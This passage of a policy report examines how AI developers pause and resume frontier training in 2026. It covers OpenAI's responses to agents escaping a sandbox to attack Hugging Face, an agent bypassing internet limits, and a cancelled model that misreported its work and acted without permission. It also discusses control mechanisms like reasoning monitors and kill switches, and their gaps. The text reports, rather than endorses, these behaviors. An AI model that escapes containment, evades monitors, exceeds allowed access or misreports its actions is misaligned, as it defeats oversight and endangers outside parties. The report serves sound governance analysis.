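| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | 2 times | The pace expected without AI, and the fastest earlier pace | Plausibly a substantial part |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, calculated by METR | About 7 times | 2022 through 2025 | The smaller part, according to OpenAI |
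| OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical | 5 times, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model must cause the improvement |

To settle the matter, OpenAI would first have to define a generation by what finished models can do, and choose a step from 2024 and a step from 2026 that are equally large on the same tests. It could then compare how long each took and state how many months of such progress count as "several". It would be harder to estimate how long the 2026 step would have taken without AI. METR (2026) explained in July that this also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. OpenAI could use its records of both, or have matched teams attempt the same research with and without its newest models.

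METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside body with enough access can do much of this, but that the result is likely to be imprecise. If METR estimated a fivefold speed-up for OpenAI with the same relative uncertainty, the interval would run from about 3.9 to 7.4. OpenAI would therefore also need to decide beforehand whether to halt when the interval included five or only when the whole interval was above five.

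## What OpenAI stopped and restarted in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, kept its largest planned training run on hold for several weeks and cancelled the release of a new model. These events are the fullest test so far of a developer's written promise to halt. The threshold involved was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement or replication. But OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt at the Critical level in almost the same words for cybersecurity and self-improvement, so how the company acted on cybersecurity is reasonable evidence of how it might act on self-improvement.

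OpenAI had already stopped and restarted one model on a smaller scale. It had designed this internal model to work on its own for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it, OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then let staff use it again under monitoring.

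### The Hugging Face incident

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out, that hundreds joined the attack, and that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model that it had not released.

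OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended.

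OpenAI said it needed the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It did not rate either model Critical, and several outside experts told Fortune that it probably should have. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three of them on July 25. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI would have safeguards at the Critical standard before it went any further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

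A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnson acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree because of the wording about severity, since the agents might not have used the most serious class of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system.

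The experts had a better case under the wording about novel attacks, which does not mention severity. The agents planned and carried out an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, over a weekend, and nobody had asked them to. The experts' reading was plausible but not certain, because OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target or that the strategy was not new.

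OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating, but a spokesperson promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. On September 1, it said a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. It had therefore not given that rating to the unreleased model in the July attack, and it did not explain in either post why the attack didn't meet the threshold.

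Some experts also suspected that OpenAI had broken its rule requiring safeguards against misalignment when it deploys models rated High in cybersecurity internally at large scale. In February, critics had accused it of skipping those safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the rule covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. As Johnson told Nolan, the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly could. OpenAI might answer that running agents in a test environment is not internal deployment, but then the rule did not cover the setting in which its models did the most damage.

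### The Critical rating for Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July attack. It announced this the next day. The restrictions began before anyone had confirmed the capability, which resembles the buffer Karnofsky recommended for if-then commitments.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Work that met the requirements continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public example of a leading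 developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said during the slowdown that it would eventually release Astra.

On August 18, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure systems, and it was prioritizing safety and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, partly to gather more evidence that they would behave as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

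Four days after that restart, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

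In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would still have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July attack, which set very hard tasks and left an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

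These results are a real improvement, though they come from OpenAI's own tests. The rollout had begun by early September (Fortune, 2026), less than a month after OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

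OpenAI slowed down although its main rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of its August and September posts on Astra. OpenAI's delay is some evidence that a company can slow down alone, but it was short, and a pause of many months would be a much harder test.

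### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no access to the live internet. It had failed to find the answer to a search task by permitted means. This was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But Kahn points out that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new protections on August 18, which suggests that those protections were insufficient.

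OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. This was broader than the summer pause, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the run "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", which had turned out to be false. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised what it did.

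The pause apparently did not cover products already on sale. On September 29, while training was still on hold, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the released model. OpenAI arguably had reason to treat training and released products differently, because it had not found the same gap in the systems that serve customers.

OpenAI resumed work on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the pause began 11 days earlier, counting from September 20, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents from the summer. If that is right, the wider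 pause lasted about six days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws and configuration errors that the company had not known about. This is a good argument for having paused everything, because repairing only the original gap would have left these routes open. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that does not rule out more difficult routes.

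In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi that the new version had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the training pause.

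OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train later models from the same base. The decision did not involve a capability threshold. Altman said the model would not have been good for users and described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month. The episode shows how quickly a safety finding can become outdated, since OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date on September 1 and the next version was less aligned later that month.

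### Thirty minutes and thirty-five seconds

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created two of the deadlines that its framework lacks, both for individual jobs rather than whole models.

Under the older rule, announced on August 18, software inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

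This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a stop. Anyone who wants the job to continue has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas under the main framework a worried employee has to persuade the leadership that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI applied the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

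The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) notes that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions when writing out their reasoning.

The September incident tested the rule within five weeks. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert from the monitoring system. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, which was about five times the rule's limit if the alert was of the highest priority.

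On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room assigns it an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number. To stop the job, a monitoring system marks the number as terminated, and every later request fails. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

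Control Room fixes the mechanical part of what went wrong in September but does less about the confusion, because the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. If every step takes as long as OpenAI allows, just over an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the end of the model's output. Control Room also works only on jobs that request its permission, so it could not stop an escaped copy.

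### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

The table sets out what OpenAI stopped, from the Hugging Face incident onwards.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about July 20 | Research jobs in which leading models could run code or reach the internet | Jobs that OpenAI had cleared one by one | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Research under the new controls | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring |
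| From August 7 | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Possible Critical capability |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and testing | Stricter security and more evidence of alignment |
| September 20 to October 1 | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Security testing; apparently, products on sale | A false assumption in the safety case |
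| From late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train later models from the same base | Worse results on alignment tests |

OpenAI followed the purpose of its promise more closely than the wording. It never stopped all development of Astra, so it fell short of the halt it had promised. But it went further than promised by keeping jobs on hold until they met the new security controls, even though it had specified those controls by August 7.

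OpenAI also did not halt work after the formal finding. By the time it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, it had restarted the large run and considered the model nearly ready for release. In its defence, stopping work on a suspicion is safer than waiting for proof, and the framework calls for safeguards during development. But the company announced the finding and declared its response sufficient in the same post, so outsiders who learned there that the line had been crossed had no time to question the plan before OpenAI declared it sufficient.

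In effect, OpenAI reinterpreted the halt to mean that each job could proceed once it was secure enough. That makes sense for cybersecurity, where the main danger is that a model will reach and damage other systems. It would work poorly for self-improvement, because every job in which a model worked on its successor might meet the security requirements. To halt recursive self-improvement, OpenAI would also have to restrict what the model works on.

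Events also moved faster than OpenAI could rewrite its framework. The September pause, the broadest of the year, came about because of an incident and a failed safety case, and the company withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. OpenAI stopped more work under rules it had made that summer, or under no published rule, than under the promise it had made in advance. This is a good sign of its willingness to stop, but it makes its next decision harder to predict.

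It is also unclear who made these decisions. In its August and September posts, OpenAI attributed the decisions on Astra only to "we". In November, it wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders can see that OpenAI stopped work, but not whether the advisory group asked for more than the leadership accepted.

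## Conditions for resuming work and proposals for shared limits

OpenAI ended its 2026 pauses when it judged its new controls good enough. Developers increasingly set out this kind of judgement in a written safety case, and the halt ends when the people responsible accept its argument. If several developers are to stop together, each needs a way to check that the others have stopped and will not restart early.

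### What a safety case has to show

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. In an ordinary test for dangerous capabilities, the developer looks for signs of danger and proceeds if it finds none. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the activity is safe, so a gap in the evidence is a reason to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that nuclear regulation already works this way. Reactor designers in the United States must show that the expected frequency of a large-scale core meltdown is less than once in 10,000 years.

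Suppose a developer wants a model that has crossed the self-improvement threshold to resume work on its successor. The developer's main claim might be that the model cannot secretly change how the successor behaves, because it can edit only certain files, people review every edit, and the reviewers catch harmful ones. Staff could test the reviewers by planting harmful edits. If the reviewers missed three in ten, the argument would fail and the halt would continue.

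OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to meaningfully improve a model's capabilities. Sam Altman announced this in September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and said that older safety frameworks had focused too much on the release of finished models. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Staff should review the training data and scoring, stress-test the model's worst behaviour, avoid training on its written reasoning, and list the risks that remain. They must also be able to pause the run and roll it back.

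Because a safety case lists its assumptions, it can also show when to stop, as it did before OpenAI's September pause.

The guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three must agree, the head of safety can block a run, which is more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has under the Preparedness Framework. But all three work for OpenAI, and the research lead will usually want the run to go ahead. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not limited to one level of management.

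### A pause that anyone can start

Hastings-Woodhouse worked out a fuller procedure for a different setting, in which the US government has taken over development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Her procedure makes a training run easy to stop and hard to restart.

| Stage | Who acts | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Any member of the technical staff, through a senior colleague on duty | A suspicion of extreme and imminent risk |
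| Within the hour | The compliance and risk monitoring teams | A report justifying the halt |
| Within several more hours | The board and a senior government official | A credible threat |
| Restart | The board | A safety case from the technical teams |

The colleague on duty has no contact with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The President can also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

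Even without an emergency, the project must stop before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and whenever the model is about to get wider access to systems or data. Each time, a supermajority of the board must approve the safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the fraction, but on a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, any four members could keep the project stopped.

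Factories have used the same principle for decades. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop it, and many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse unsafe work. An AI project has more reason to worry that someone will fake a safety concern to sabotage it. Under this design, such a person could stop work for about an hour, and a longer halt would need a senior colleague's approval. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause and require a quick answer from the compliance team, but that would work only if the danger developed slowly enough.

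A private developer could adopt the first stage immediately. It would probably have helped OpenAI in September, when staff were unsure whether a flagged run should have stopped. The last stage would be harder to copy, because Hastings-Woodhouse's board is made up of technical experts who have legal authority from Congress, and the project has no domestic competitors. A company's directors have to consider rivals who keep working during a halt.

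Hastings-Woodhouse and OpenAI disagree more deeply about what to do when nobody can write a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. OpenAI has similar doubts, but treats full rigour as an "aspirational north star" and carries on with the best argument it has. If a model could build its successor, Hastings-Woodhouse's approach seems better, because the developer might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

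### Halts with no written end

Anthropic has not published a condition for ending its latest delay. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

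*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as meeting the conditions. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. In an October filing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic is legally liable for that statement, but the filing doesn't help outsiders judge whether the work is finished.

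Without a written condition for resuming work, managers can end a halt for commercial reasons and describe the decision as a safety judgement. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, but outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. Companies do face commercial pressure to restart early. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. With a published condition, a company that restarted early would have to explain which part it had not met, though the pressure would remain.

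The lack of a clear condition for ending a halt can also prevent it from starting. Managers can estimate the cost of a halt that lasts until engineers close a known security gap, but not of one that lasts until alignment is "good enough". In the second case, they have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not quite crossed the line. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisations to favour staff who make less cautious assessments, which would make that conclusion even more likely.

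A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because everyone knows when it ends. Anthropic is trying one out. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research intended to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, for models much more capable than their predecessors.

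Such a rule could slow recursive self-improvement considerably. If each generation took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, and depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations a year from 13 to about nine, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to three or four. But waiting does not show that the model is safe, so a wait works best as a minimum, with a safety case still due at the end. The rule also depends on who decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what qualifies.

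### Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown

The main objection to pausing alone is that a developer would lose ground to its rivals, and a joint pause reduces that loss. In its June 2026 report on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the *option* to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

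According to Gordon Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. The company used arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few details. Goldstein thought Anthropic was right to give the warning but had understated the obstacles.

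Others doubted that Anthropic's call was sincere. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that it came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead" and that a pause was impossible anyway, because Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk did endorse Amodei's later call in September for a slower pace. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would not limit self-improvement.

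A promise to stop if others verifiably stop is useful in the stag hunt that Conitzer described, where each developer would hold back if it could be sure the others would too. But the promise alone does not make anyone stop, because every developer can wait for another to go first. Developers also need a way to check that others have stopped, since a training run is invisible from outside and a rival's assurance is a weak reason to give up a lead.

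### Evaluators inside the companies

To address the problem of verification, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each developer give a team from an outside organisation such as METR permanent, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

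Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do it too. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. An evaluator with that kind of access could confirm when a training run stopped and started, which would answer much of the objection that Anthropic's delay could not be verified.

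In practice, evaluators have received less access than companies promised. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies are doing useful things but not showing evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Some of that caution is reasonable, since an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry secrets. But to judge the self-improvement threshold, evaluators need the details that a company most wants to protect, such as how its models speed up research. Even with full access, evaluators could only report a broken promise and could not stop a run.

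### The planned standards body

Evaluators also need a common standard to check against. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they had in mind something like the financial industry's self-regulator, which oversees American brokers and investment firms. The companies hope to launch the body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would have no government oversight, an important difference from the financial regulator, which answers to a federal agency.

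The companies had first wanted to work with the government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-backed body in July, and the White House had drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, who relays The Information's reporting. The same article lists what the body would do:

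- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- accredit independent auditors.

The body's most important role in a halt could be to spell out the voluntary commitments. For example, it could define what OpenAI must have in place before resuming work on a model at the Critical level. But none of its reported functions would let it order a halt or refuse a restart, and support for testing before release would come too late for a model that a company uses only internally.

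Membership is another weakness. The planners do not expect Meta or most developers of open models to face evaluation at first, although they could later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some people in the industry worry that the founders will write standards that keep smaller competitors out.

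### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a more specific kind of shared limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

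The proposal relies partly on perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token and equals the exponential of the pretraining loss. At a loss of 0.76, for example, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.1 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki had suggested the measure eight days earlier. He wanted an industry standard that specified a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", for example a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is an if-then commitment that states in advance the conditions for resuming work, which most existing promises to halt do not do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, so the proposal is not yet complete. He predicted further transformative capabilities at a loss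 of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would be choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens.

A limit on loss has a practical advantage over most capability thresholds, because developers can track the loss during training and stop before they finish the model. However, loss figures from different developers are hard to compare, because each developer trains on its own data and tests on its own text. A shared limit would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

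Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought the measure insufficient, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He showed this using the scores of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

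| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the number, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger recent models, by contrast, scored better on its automated alignment tests than its smaller ones, although Kaplan cautioned that the larger models may also be better at recognising a test.

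His evidence is strong against using perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman had proposed using it alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki had already listed the same weakness. Kaplan also conceded that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where monitors of written reasoning cannot read it. A falling loss may therefore be a sign that monitoring is about to become harder, which is a better reason to use OpenAI's measure than its value as a score for intelligence. OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first limit to concern this same monitoring problem.

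Kaplan would rather combine several methods: capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. These would miss less but leave more room for argument about whether a developer had crossed the line, as METR's wide interval for Anthropic's acceleration shows. A loss limit set well ahead of the danger could serve as a crude backstop, with Kaplan's tests as the main trigger.

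### The antitrust obstacle

If competing companies agreed to stop, they would also be agreeing to hold back better products, which antitrust law normally forbids. This concern predates the 2026 proposals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention, and cites an earlier request from Anthropic for official guidance on what companies may do. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the most serious form of the antitrust problem.

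In September, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Both may be right. A company can publish its safety cases or admit evaluators on its own, but a joint limit on training requires agreement between companies, which may be legally difficult without government support. That support looked unlikely at the time. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

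The legal risk probably depends on how explicit the coordination is. A signed limit on pretraining loss would be plain evidence of an agreement, while executives can praise the same essay without having agreed on anything.

Policymakers could give safety cooperation clearer legal protection, as recommended in Lawfare. The kind of guidance Anthropic requested would help, but it would show only what officials intend to prosecute and would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

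The uncertainty also encourages developers to slow down without announcing it, so rivals cannot count on the slowdown and outsiders cannot check it. In late September, thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its next large models for a while in response to OpenAI's cancelled release, but advised it not to announce or promise anything, because of the legal risk. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid that risk, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

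## Telling governments, and what governments can order

The American state laws on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. They do not limit how far or how fast a developer may train a model. Most of the incidents they list involve serious harm, so a developer whose model crossed the self-improvement threshold in the laboratory would not have to tell any of these governments promptly. If a model copied itself to outside computers, its developer would have five days to report it under the EU's voluntary code of practice, but might not have to report it in California at all.

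Few authorities can order a halt. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but the developer could keep training it and using it internally.

### Who must hear, and how soon

California's law, the first of three similar state laws, has applied since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

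- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

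New York and Illinois have adopted the same four-part definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's reporting rules (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) take effect on January 1, 2027, as do most of the Illinois provisions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

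New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's main deadline is 15 days. The 72 hours also start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, so a developer there could argue that they do not start until its investigation is complete.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to notify the Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The Act requires this "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act.

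| Rules | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
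| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| All three states | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same state office or agency | Every three months, or on another schedule |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days from awareness |
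| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's removal of its own weights | As above | 5 days from awareness |
| EU code | A death | As above | 10 days from awareness |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | As above | 15 days from awareness |

The EU code gives a developer less time to report an escaped model than to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if authorities need early notice of anything that may still be spreading. The first report need not explain the root cause. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

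### A threshold crossed in the laboratory

Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model meets its self-improvement threshold. The model has followed its instructions and nobody has been hurt. The developer starts using it to design the next model.

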